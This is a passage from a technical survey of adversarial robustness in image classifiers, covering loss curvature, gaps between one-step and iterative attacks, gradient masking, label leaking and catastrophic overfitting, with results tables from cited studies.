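Walter and colleagues then varied the sharpness of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 without retraining it, by multiplying its final-layer weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. In their model this multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it changes the network's confidence but not its predicted labels. Larger factors made the loss almost flat around each image up to some distance, beyond which it rose abruptly.

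The linear model with a lead of 5 behaves the same way. Multiplying its logits by ten leaves the boundary 5 units away, but it reduces the loss at a distance of 4 from 0.31 to 0.00005 and raises the loss at a distance of 6 from 1.3 to 10.

They also tracked sharpness during a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8 gray levels. Sharpness peaked at the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept increasing. The attack had moved the image into a broad, flat region where the network was confident and wrong. Sharpness fell there because the factor pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is small for any confident prediction, correct or not. Low curvature of the loss at an image may therefore result from the network's confidence rather than a distant boundary.

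### Absolute and relative curvature

Like Taylor error, curvature depends on a function's scale. Dividing a function by 100 also divides its curvature by 100 but leaves its departure scale unchanged, so only a relative measure can show how close the function is to linear.

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, proposed a relative measure called normalised curvature:

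C = ‖H‖ / ‖g‖

Here ‖H‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian. (They add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) For a perturbation of length r, the largest possible first-order change is r‖g‖. If C is the largest normalised curvature within that distance, they prove that the Taylor error is at most ½rC·e^(rC) times that change. The error is therefore below 10% of r‖g‖ if r is less than about 0.17/C.

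They compared several ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They replaced the ReLUs with a very close smooth approximation so that second derivatives would be well defined. They also designed a low-curvature network, which uses gentler activation functions and limits how much each layer can stretch its input. The table gives averages over test images, along with accuracy under a PGD attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.1.

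| Training | Gradient length | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 37.6% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 64.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 61.1% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 39.7% |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 63.4% |

Adversarial training reduced the Hessian norm about twelvefold but reduced normalised curvature only about fourfold, so much of the drop in the Hessian norm came from a smaller gradient.

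The low-curvature network is a test of whether relative linearity makes a network robust. Its normalised curvature was close to that of the adversarially trained network, but it was almost as easy to fool as the ordinary network and had an equally steep gradient. The network trained with a gradient penalty had higher normalised curvature and was far more robust. Combining low curvature with the gradient penalty raised accuracy under attack by only about two percentage points.

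In this experiment, reducing the slope mattered much more than reducing the relative curvature, which weakens the case that adversarial training works mainly by lowering curvature. The curvature penalty from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also reduced the gradient's length to 8.9 in this comparison, so its benefits may come partly from the smaller slope. However, Srinivas and colleagues measured curvature at a single point, and curvature over the length of an attack could matter more.

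Normalised curvature removes one effect of confidence. In the linear two-class model, the gradient's length is (1 − p)‖w‖ and the Hessian's norm is p(1 − p)‖w‖². The factor 1 − p, which is tiny for images the network has fitted confidently, cancels out, leaving C = p‖w‖. Consistent with this, Srinivas and colleagues also found that the ordinary network's gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while normalised curvature differed by only 2.5%.

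By the same formula, C is not zero for this model even though its logits are exactly linear, and it shrinks if the logits become less steep. A fall in the normalised curvature of the loss can therefore come from less steep logits as well as from more linear ones.

These distinctions help explain the results for robust ImageNet models. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* measures linearity error by drawing two random perturbations of up to 4 gray levels and picking a random point on the line between them. The error is the squared difference between the loss at that point and the value interpolated from the losses at the two ends. Its geometric mean across images was about 190 times smaller in the adversarially trained Swin transformer than in the ordinary one, which corresponds to a 14-fold reduction in the difference before squaring.

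The average gradient length fell much further, about 93-fold, from 28.7 to 0.31. The smaller slope is more than enough to explain the lower error, so these figures are not evidence that the robust model was closer to linear in relative terms. The comparison is rough because both quantities vary widely between images, but it agrees with Szymkowiak and colleagues' finding that adversarial training with Euclidean budgets greatly reduced ResNet-50's predicted response and left its departure scale almost unchanged.

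Normalised curvature seems to contradict this, since it fell from about 10,000 in the ordinary Swin transformer to 2.2 in the adversarially trained one. Less steep logits could explain part of the fall, and a few extreme images may dominate the ordinary model's average, whose standard deviation was about 100,000. The two studies also used different measures. Normalised curvature describes the loss in its most curved direction at the image itself, while the departure scales describe how far one can move in random directions before features depart from their predicted values. Szymkowiak and colleagues did find a longer linear range in a vision transformer trained with the same max-norm budget of 4 gray levels, but it was only about three times as long.

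## Comparing one-step attacks with iterative attacks

Researchers who evaluate a network's robustness often report its accuracy under both FGSM and PGD. The gap between the two is a rough test of how linear the network is over the whole perturbation budget.

### Why the gap is a test of linearity

Suppose the loss is exactly linear within the budget, so that any perturbation δ raises it by g·δ. If no entry of δ is larger than ε, then

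g·δ ≤ Σ |gᵢ||δᵢ| ≤ ε Σ |gᵢ|

and δ = ε · sign(g) turns both inequalities into equalities. No perturbation within the budget can therefore raise the loss more than FGSM does. PGD computes the same gradient at every step and ends at the same point.

With a curved loss, a single step can go wrong. Take an image with two pixels, each of which may change by up to 1, and suppose that changes of a and b raise the loss by

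3a + b − 3ab

The gradient at the image is (3, 1), so FGSM changes both pixels by 1. The first-order approximation gives a rise in loss of 4, but the actual rise is 1. The step is too long, since the rise peaks at 1.33 two thirds of the way along. It also moves the second pixel in the wrong direction, because increasing b lowers the loss once a exceeds one third. PGD with steps of 0.2 first increases both a and b to 0.4. The gradient for b is then negative, so PGD starts to decrease b while still increasing a. After nine steps in total, it reaches a = 1 and b = −1, where the rise is 5.

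FGSM can be the best attack even when the loss isn't linear. If no component of the gradient changes sign within the budget, FGSM still reaches the point with the highest loss, however much the gradient's length varies. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, although the loss is curved. Their logistic classifier, trained to tell MNIST 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25, which is the highest error rate any attack with that budget could have caused.

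Conversely, when there are more than two classes, a gap can appear even if every logit is exactly linear, because the gap reflects nonlinearity in the loss. Suppose the correct class's logit is always 0, a single input can change by an amount u between −1 and 1, and the two wrong classes have logits −1 + 0.5u and −4 − 5u. At u = 0 the first wrong class is much more probable than the second, so raising u slightly increases the loss. FGSM therefore moves to u = 1, where both wrong logits are still negative and the label is unchanged. But at u = −1 the second wrong class has a logit of 1, so the input is misclassified. PGD finds this point if it starts from a random u below about −0.13.

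### Before and after adversarial fine-tuning

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4 gray levels, before and after adversarial fine-tuning. The table gives its accuracy under each attack.

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool (max-norm version) | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially fine-tuned | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

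Of the images that the normal network still classified correctly under FGSM, it misclassified at least 99.5% under 20-step PGD. If the loss had been linear over 4 gray levels, PGD would have caused almost no additional errors. After fine-tuning, the accuracy gap between the two attacks shrank from 37.8 percentage points to 4.1.

Fine-tuning made the network more robust by limiting how high the loss could rise within the budget. It also let an attacker find a larger share of that rise from a single gradient, which narrowed the gap between one-step and iterative attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this result somewhat paradoxical, since the more robust network is also "easier to fool", in the sense that simple attacks work nearly as well as complex ones. The fine-tuned network wasn't easier to fool in absolute terms, because FGSM left it with 61.0% accuracy and the normal network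 with 38.0%.

They attribute the smaller gap to lower curvature, but a weaker response to perturbations could also shrink it. Suppose the correct class's lead varies evenly from 0 to 20 logits across images, and FGSM reduces every lead by 6 while PGD reduces it by 20. Accuracy is 70% under FGSM and 0% under PGD. If the network responded a tenth as strongly, the reductions would be 0.6 and 2, and the accuracies would be 97% and 90%. The gap would fall from 70 points to 7, even though FGSM's reduction would still be 30% of PGD's. Both causes probably contributed to the result on CIFAR-10, since Srinivas and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered both the gradient's length and the normalised curvature.

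### Comparisons from 2016 to 2026

Large-scale comparisons began when Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked Inception v3, a convolutional network, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but accuracy then stayed roughly constant up to a budget of 32 gray levels. This is hard to reconcile with linearity, under which a budget of 32 would change every logit 16 times as much as a budget of 2. They also introduced the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without a random starting point, and found it stronger than FGSM at budgets below 48 gray levels.

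Their follow-up, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), gives exact figures for a normally trained Inception v3. Two of the attacks in the table push the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, one in a single step and the other in many. The basic iterative method instead raises the loss on the true class.

| Attack | 2 gray levels | 4 | 8 | 16 |
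|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Basic iterative | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

For the attacks on the least likely class, the accuracy gap between the one-step and iterative versions grew from 7.5 points at 2 gray levels to 28.8 at 16. Accuracy under the one-step attack rose between 8 and 16 gray levels. If the logits were linear, an image that lost its correct label along a straight path could not regain it farther out.

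At small budgets the two kinds of attack behave more alike. For a fully connected MNIST network, Cubuk and colleagues found that the added error grew as ε^1.2 under FGSM and ε^1.3 under 20-step PGD. With these exponents, a tenfold increase in the budget changes the ratio of the two errors by only about 26%, though the errors themselves may still differ in size.

For networks trained with PGD, Mądry and colleagues found moderate gaps between one-step and iterative attacks at larger budgets. Their CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8 gray levels, was 56.1% accurate under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under 40-step PGD. It fell to 89.3% when they used 100 steps and repeated the attack from 20 random starting points. That was only 6.3 points lower than under FGSM, but the error rate was more than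 twice as high.

When Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from different points, they found many different local maxima, with nearly equal losses but perturbations almost perpendicular to one another. If the loss were linear, every run would have ended at the same point. The loss was also lower halfway between two such maxima than at either one, whereas a linear loss would have stayed about the same. Some of the adversarial perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image, so to first order they should have lowered the loss.

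Recent robust networks show gaps of similar size. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested two CIFAR-10 networks trained with 10-step PGD. A PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, was 54.38% accurate under FGSM, 50.60% under 10-step PGD and 46.15% under AutoAttack. For a larger WideResNet-28, the accuracies were 57.04%, 51.89% and 47.17%. In both networks, the drop in accuracy from FGSM to 10-step PGD was about half the drop from FGSM to AutoAttack.

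### Comparing losses and perturbations

Accuracy measures only whether the label changed, so researchers have also compared the losses that the attacks reach. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports the ratio of the loss after a one-step attack to the loss after an iterative attack, for 1,000 ImageNet images. The ratio would be 1 if the loss were linear and both attacks were maximizing it. For a normally trained Inception v3, it averaged 0.19.

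This ratio can reveal nonlinearity that accuracy does not. If one step raises the loss to 3 and an iterative attack raises it to 16, both have almost certainly changed the predicted label, but the ratio is 0.19. However, the one-step attack here aimed at the least likely class, which raises the loss on the true class only indirectly, so this choice of target may account for part of the one-step attack's lower loss.

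Tramèr and colleagues also measured the cosine between the two attacks' perturbations, which averaged 0.13 for the same network. If every pixel value moves by the full budget, a cosine of 0.13 means that the attacks agree on the direction of about 56% of the changes, barely more than chance. (In a network trained to defeat one-step attacks, the ratio fell to 0.07 and the cosine to 0.02.)

A low cosine can exaggerate the nonlinearity, because it gives equal weight to pixels that hardly affect the loss. Suppose a fifth of the pixels account for 90% of the sum of absolute gradient entries. If two attacks change those pixels in the same direction and the rest in random directions, their cosine is only 0.2. Yet, to first order, each can achieve at least about 90% of the largest possible rise in loss.

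A single-gradient attack from Tramèr and colleagues also tests local linearity. It adds a small random perturbation to the image, computes the gradient there, and takes one step using that gradient, keeping the total perturbation within the same limit as FGSM. If the loss were linear, the random part would waste some of the allowed perturbation. But the attack beat FGSM on networks trained with and without adversarial examples, so the gradient at the original image did not give the best direction for the attack step.

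One can also compare the gradients before and after a step. Teymourian and colleagues show that for a short step of length α in direction v, the cosine between them falls below 1 by about

(α²/2) · ‖h‖²

where h is the part of Hv/‖g‖ perpendicular to the gradient g. Curvature along the gradient changes its length but not its direction, so this measure ignores it. In a two-class model with linear logits, the softmax adds curvature only along the gradient, so the cosine stays at exactly 1.

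Stable gradients don't imply a particular level of robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small convolutional networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Two adversarially trained networks had substantially different accuracies under attack, but their loss curves and the cosines between successive gradients were similar. The number of steps before the predicted label changed distinguished the networks better.

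The gap also depends on the kind of budget. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) compares the weight gradients that one-step and multi-step attacks produce on robust CIFAR-10 models. The average distance between these gradients was five orders of magnitude greater when the budget limited the number of altered pixels, even to just one, than under max-norm or Euclidean budgets. An attack that alters few pixels can still move each one across its whole range, which is a long way to extrapolate from one gradient. But the paper used a different model for each kind of budget, so differences in training could also contribute.

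### What else produces or hides a gap

An iterative attack may never reach the edge of the budget if its steps are too small. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a small network that detects phishing web addresses, with budgets of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The network's accuracy, averaged over these budgets, was 61.0% under FGSM and 72.5% under PGD, so the iterative attack looked weaker. But PGD took ten steps of 0.01, which could move a feature by only 0.1, and it became the stronger attack when they enlarged the steps. An attack that starts from a random point may need to move a feature by up to twice the budget to reach the opposite edge.

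*SDM* (2026) notes that even with suitable steps, PGD can get stuck at a local maximum and is sensitive to its settings. Implementation errors can also weaken an attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that APGD, the version of PGD with adaptive steps, was close to the best available attack in one software library and much weaker in another. Adding steps doesn't always make PGD strong enough. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network kept 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8 gray levels.

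Part of AutoAttack's advantage comes from the different losses and targets of its component attacks, rather than from following a curved loss, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes. In the three-class example, where the logits are linear, an attack aimed at the second wrong class would succeed in one step. A fair test of linearity should therefore use the same loss and target for the one-step and iterative attacks.

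In the table for Inception v3, the gap between one-step and iterative attacks depends strongly on the attack's objective. At 16 gray levels, the basic iterative method lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points more than the one-step attack aimed at the least likely class. When the iterative attack also targeted that class, with the same step size and number of steps, the gap widened to 28.8 points. The least likely class is a poor target at very small budgets, where Cubuk and colleagues found that the error from the one-step version grew roughly as the square of the budget, while the error from FGSM grew nearly in proportion to it.

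Pixel clipping, which keeps values between black and white, doesn't create a gap between one-step and iterative attacks under a max-norm budget if the loss is linear. Each pixel still has its own range, and the best value is the end of that range indicated by the gradient's sign. Clipping makes the loss rise by less than ε times the sum of absolute gradient entries, and this shortfall can look like Taylor error. Under a Euclidean budget, clipping can create a gap even with a linear loss, because a clipped one-step perturbation is shorter than the budget allows and an iterative attack can use the remaining length on other pixels.

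A saturated softmax can hide a gap between FGSM and PGD or create one. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic high confidence alone doesn't weaken it. But in 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct class leads by about 17 logits, its probability can round to exactly 1, which removes part of the gradient. If the lead exceeds about 100, the whole gradient can round to zero. If every gradient the attacks compute is zero, both fail and there is no gap, however vulnerable the network is. If PGD's random start restores a usable gradient, PGD can succeed where FGSM fails, even if the logits are linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness.

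The gap also disappears when both attacks fool the network on nearly every image. In the 2014 experiments, FGSM fooled the maxout network on nearly nine in ten MNIST digits, so a stronger attack could cause few additional errors. Durgule's normally trained network mostly failed after PGD's first update, which used a quarter of the budget. *Beyond Accuracy* avoids AutoAttack partly because AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. The attacks can differ more at smaller budgets, but if the budget is too small, neither changes many predictions.

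### What a small gap licenses

A small gap between a network's accuracy under FGSM and under PGD means that one gradient is usually enough to find a successful perturbation when PGD can find one, provided that the PGD attack is strong and both accuracies are well above zero and well below the clean accuracy. FGSM is then a reasonable substitute for PGD on that network at that perturbation budget, and it needs less computation. This may not hold at a larger budget, or after further training on FGSM examples, which can make a network resist FGSM without making it robust.

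The gap between one-step and iterative attacks can be small even when the gradient changes a lot. In the earlier two-class model with linear logits, the loss gradient grew about 106-fold along the attack path, but FGSM was still the best possible attack because none of the gradient's components changed sign. A small gap also does not show that a network's features follow their first-order prediction. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that this prediction typically failed for perturbations smaller than one gray level, even in the adversarially trained encoders they tested.

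A large gap is easier to interpret than a small one, because a weak iterative attack or a budget that fools nearly every image can only make the gap smaller. The 37.8-point gap on CIFAR-10 is therefore strong evidence that the normal network's loss was far from linear over 4 gray levels. It is weaker evidence about the logits, because the softmax and competition between wrong classes could cause part of the gap.

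## Gradient masking in models trained on one-step attacks

When a network trains on FGSM examples, its gradients can stop pointing to the perturbations that fool it. Gradient-based attacks then fail even though the network is still vulnerable. Researchers call this gradient masking. In networks trained on voting data, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traced masking to predictions so confident that the gradients rounded to zero. One-step adversarial training can instead produce gradients that are large but misleading.

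### Two ways to lower the training loss

One-step adversarial training replaces the highest loss within the budget with the loss at the end of a single gradient step. Write δ₁ for the one-step perturbation and let the maximum run over every perturbation δ within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a flexible enough network can then minimize its training loss in two very different ways. It can become robust:

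L(x + δ₁) ≈ max L(x + δ) ≈ 0

In this case the one-step attack finds nearly the worst perturbation available, and even that perturbation does almost no harm. Alternatively, the network can make the attack fail:

L(x + δ₁) ≪ max L(x + δ)

Here the loss is low where the single step ends but much higher elsewhere within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum. A low training loss is not enough to tell it apart from real robustness, because the training loss includes only the left-hand side of each formula. The network's weights determine both the perturbation and the loss on the perturbed image, so training can reduce the loss by weakening the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

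A small bend in the loss near the image is enough to mislead FGSM. Suppose an image has one pixel, which may change by up to 1 in either direction, and the loss at the original image is 0.5. As the pixel value increases, the loss falls to 0.4 at a distance of 0.1, then climbs to 4 at a distance of 1. As the pixel value decreases, the loss rises to 0.6 at a distance of 0.1, then falls to 0.1 at a distance of 1. FGSM follows the slope at the original image, so it lowers the pixel value by 1 and ends at a loss of 0.1, although raising the value by 1 would have given a loss of 4. The gradient is misleading only within 0.1 of the image, but FGSM computes its only gradient there.

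### Measurements on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the degenerate minimum in an Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks of up to 16 gray levels. These attacks targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The table compares this network with a normally trained Inception v3.

| Measurement | Normal training | One-step adversarial training |
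|---|---|---|
| Loss after one-step attack ÷ loss after iterative attack | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Cosine between one-step and iterative perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average gradient length | 0.10 | 0.17 |

After adversarial training, the ratio of the one-step attack's loss to the iterative attack's loss was much smaller, and the two attacks' perturbations were almost completely dissimilar. The true ratios could be even lower, because the iterative attack may not find the maximum loss. The ratio also fell in a second architecture, Inception-ResNet v2, from 0.17 to 0.08.

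The loss became steeper at the images, with the gradient's length growing by 70%, yet following its slope did less damage than before. This rules out the simpler explanation that the loss had just become flat around each image. A flat loss would also limit the damage from a one-step attack, but the gradient would have shrunk.

Tramèr and colleagues also plotted the loss over two-dimensional slices through individual images. One axis was the sign of the network's own gradient, and the other was a perpendicular direction taken from another Inception model's gradient. The loss curved sharply near the image, and its slope there poorly predicted its shape farther out. The plots cover only a few images, but they show curvature that could produce the averages in the table.

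### How far the bend extends

Two further attacks test whether high-loss perturbations still exist within the budget and how far from the image the gradient is misleading. The table gives error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16 gray levels. "Adversarial" refers to models trained on one-step attacks, and all the attacks target the least likely class.

| Attack | Inception v3, normal | Inception v3, adversarial | Inception-ResNet v2, normal | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial |
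|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| One step, own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| One step, gradient of a normal Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

An attack computed on the target network should normally be stronger than one computed on another network. This was true of the normally trained networks, but one-step adversarial training reversed the order. In the adversarially trained Inception v3, perturbations computed from its own gradient added 4.6 percentage points of error, while those computed on Inception v4 added 14.3. The Inception v4 perturbations don't depend on the target's gradient, so a bend in the loss surface near the image can't weaken them. Their success shows that the loss is high at points 16 gray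 levels from the image. The bend therefore covers less than the full perturbation budget, but these results don't show how much less.

Perturbations from the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks. They fooled Inception v4 on 31.1% of images, while those from the normal Inception v3 fooled it on 39.2%. Adversarial training had therefore made the network produce weaker perturbations, as well as making it more resistant to strong ones. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, saw the same effect on CIFAR-10 with 20-layer residual networks. One-step perturbations from a normal network reduced another normal network's accuracy to 16.2%, but those from an adversarially trained network reduced it only to 31.6%.

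The random-step attack, which computes its gradient after a random move, better indicates how large the bend is. Here the random move and the gradient step each changed every pixel by 8 gray levels. If the loss were linear, this attack would on average raise the loss only half as much as an ordinary one-step attack.

Instead, the attack raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. The gradient was much more useful after a random step of 8 gray levels than at the original image, so for many images the region where the gradient is misleading extends less than 8 gray levels in a typical random direction. This is only an upper limit, because Tramèr and colleagues report results for only one random step size.

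The two-step attack also moves up to 8 gray levels before computing its final gradient, but it makes that move along the network's own gradient. It produced an error rate of 58.3%, lower than the random-step attack's, so for this network the gradient at the image was a worse first step than a random direction. In the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, the two-step attack was slightly stronger than the random-step attack. The random step also helped against the normal networks, so some local irregularity exists without adversarial training. The gain in the normal Inception v3 was smaller, however, at 10 points compared with 38 after adversarial training.

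Masking also seems to affect some images far more than others. For 500 images that each network classified correctly, Tramèr and colleagues searched for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that were aligned with the gradient and fooled the network. In the adversarially trained Inception v3, with budgets of 10 gray levels or more, they found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the rest. Some of the images with none may be safe, but 80% of the correctly classified images is about 62% of all images, and only 35% of all images survived the random-step attack. So for more than a quarter of all images, the gradient at the image probably hid a perturbation that a random step could expose.

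Adding a random step to the training attack, so that it never computed its gradient at the original image, did not make an MNIST network robust. Tramèr and colleagues trained the network on these random-step attacks until it classified more than 90% of the resulting images correctly, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 18.0%.

### Label leaking

A year before Tramèr and colleagues described the degenerate minimum, Kurakin and colleagues found that an Inception v3 network trained on FGSM examples classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Its ImageNet accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, 86.2% on images that FGSM had perturbed by up to 2 gray levels, and 88.7% on images perturbed by up to 8.

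Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and a single step is such a simple and predictable transformation that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The effect vanished when they used attacks that don't require the correct label. A network trained and tested on one-step attacks that targeted the least likely class was 77.3% accurate on clean images and 73.4% accurate on images perturbed by up to 8 gray levels. The effect also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

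Label leaking is stronger evidence of nonlinearity than an ordinary gap between FGSM and PGD, which the softmax can help create. If the logits are exactly linear, the loss never falls below its first-order prediction, so an FGSM step can lower the loss only if the logits change nonlinearly. Accuracy is a less exact guide than loss when there are many classes, but a 12-point rise in accuracy would be hard to explain unless the loss fell on many images.

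He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested directly whether a network can infer a label from a perturbation. They gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random label and used FGSM to raise the loss on that label, which should make the network less likely to predict it. A network that had lost its robustness during FGSM training with a budget of 16 gray levels instead became more likely to predict the random label, and at the peak did so for more than 90% of the images. With a budget of 8, the peak was about 40%.

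For one test image, small attack steps fooled the network, as expected from the gradient, but steps close to the training budget made it more confident in the label used to compute the attack. The network relied on very few components to recognize these perturbations. In a network trained with a budget of 8 gray levels, removing a single first-layer channel cut accuracy on FGSM examples from 99.3% to 13.0% but changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

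*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares such perturbations to backdoor triggers, patterns that a network has learned to associate with a label. In the paper, a CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step attacks with a budget of 16 gray levels was 76.6% accurate under FGSM and 0% accurate under 10-step PGD. With an added penalty that discouraged perturbations for the same class from sharing a pattern, the accuracies were 44.2% and 34.0%. This suggests that a recognizable class pattern contributed to the failure, although the penalty could also have helped by making the perturbations more varied.

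A network can mask its gradients without label leaking. Tramèr and colleagues studied an Inception v3 trained on attacks that never used the correct label. They trained their own MNIST networks also without the correct label, computing FGSM from the predicted label instead. In one of these networks, the ratio of one-step loss to iterative loss still fell from 0.17 to nearly zero.

Label leaking also explains little of the improvement under FGSM in the 2014 MNIST results. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained maxout network from those results and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. This doesn't rule out other kinds of masking.

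### When the masking develops

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples and compared its average loss under FGSM and PGD at different stages of training. After 4,000 iterations, the two attacks produced similar losses at a budget of 8 gray levels. By 60,000 iterations, the loss was much higher under PGD than under FGSM. Plots of the loss around an image showed no sharp curvature at the early stage but a pronounced bend at the late one.

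They also tracked the distance between the logits that FGSM and an iterative attack produced for the same images. It was small at first and began to increase after about 8,000 training iterations. When they trained the same architecture on PGD examples instead, the distance stayed relatively small throughout, as did the gap between the losses under the two attacks. So neither long training nor adversarial training in general inevitably produces the bend.

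At the end of training, the FGSM-trained network's accuracy was 94.04% on clean images, 98.54% under FGSM and 0.01% under 20-step PGD. Its average loss no longer rose steadily with the size of the FGSM step, while the PGD-trained network's loss did rise steadily.

Their companion paper, *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (Vivek and Babu, 2020), tracks a simpler measure on MNIST, the loss on FGSM examples divided by the loss on the clean originals. During FGSM training, this ratio rose, then fell rapidly, dropping below 1 after about 2,000 iterations. From then on, the training attack lowered the average loss, which is impossible if the logits are linear. During multi-step training, the ratio rose and then levelled off.

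Vivek and Babu also tested the network on a fixed set of FGSM examples computed on a separate, normally trained network. The loss on this set began to rise at about the time the ratio began to fall. The network was therefore getting worse at classifying perturbations it could not influence, while FGSM examples computed on the network itself appeared to be losing their effect. Vivek and Babu interpret this as overfitting, which they reduced by applying dropout after every nonlinear layer, with a rate that declined during training.

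The change can also be abrupt. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracked a CIFAR-10 network in which the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00 within 100 batches. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this kind of failure catastrophic overfitting.

### Hidden vulnerability

When FGSM training causes gradient masking, the one-step attack stops working, but adversarial examples remain about as close to the original images as they are with normal training. Vivek and Babu measured the distance with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches iteratively for the smallest Euclidean perturbation that changes the label. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations it found had an average length of 0.12 for a normally trained network, 0.10 for the FGSM-trained network, and 0.88 for a PGD-trained network.

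The iterative attacks that Kurakin and colleagues ran on ImageNet led to the same conclusion. Their Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks was 73.9% accurate under a one-step attack of 16 gray levels, but only 1.5% accurate under the iterative version of that attack. A normally trained network was 0.7% accurate under the iterative version. Under another iterative attack, the basic iterative method, the Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks was 23.2% accurate, slightly less than the normal network's 25.9%.

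A network trained on one-step attacks can become strongly nonlinear around its training images and remain almost as easy to fool. The added nonlinearity makes the gradient at the image less useful to an attacker, but it does not lower the loss everywhere within the perturbation budget. The 2014 hypothesis that near-linearity makes networks vulnerable therefore does not imply that a less linear network will be more robust. These results do not refute the hypothesis for ordinary networks, because nonlinearity confined to a small region around an image can leave the network's response farther away largely unchanged.

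Removing some of the masking does not make a network robust either. Tramèr and colleagues tried ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the one-step perturbations from other, fixed networks. The network in training cannot weaken those perturbations, so it has to learn to classify the perturbed inputs correctly. In two Inception v3 networks trained this way, the ratio of one-step loss to iterative loss was 0.13 and 0.18, compared with 0.07 for the network trained on its own one-step attacks and 0.19 for the normal network. The highest error rate from any attack computed on another network fell from 40.8% to about 34%. But random-step attacks computed on the networks themselves were about as damaging as before.

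Multi-step training can also leave some masking. In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested an MNIST network trained on PGD with a max-norm budget of 0.3. The network appeared to be 92.8% accurate under PGD with a Euclidean budget of 4, but its accuracy fell to zero when they averaged the gradient over many randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step. The same averaging only lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 91.3% against max-norm attacks. Li and colleagues attribute the masking to a loss that is nearly flat around each image, unlike the steep, bent loss in the Inception networks. They did not observe similar results on CIFAR-10.

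## Sudden loss of linearity during fast adversarial training

One-step adversarial training is fast because it computes one gradient to attack each batch of images, whereas 10-step PGD computes ten. It can work well for many epochs (passes through the training images) and then fail almost at once. Accuracy under PGD drops to about zero, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, rises sharply. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, is an abrupt form of gradient masking in which training reaches the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described. Because the change is so fast, researchers can compare a network just before and just after it loses its linearity. They can also try to prevent the collapse by making the loss more linear, which helps test whether lost linearity is the cause.

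### When the collapse happens

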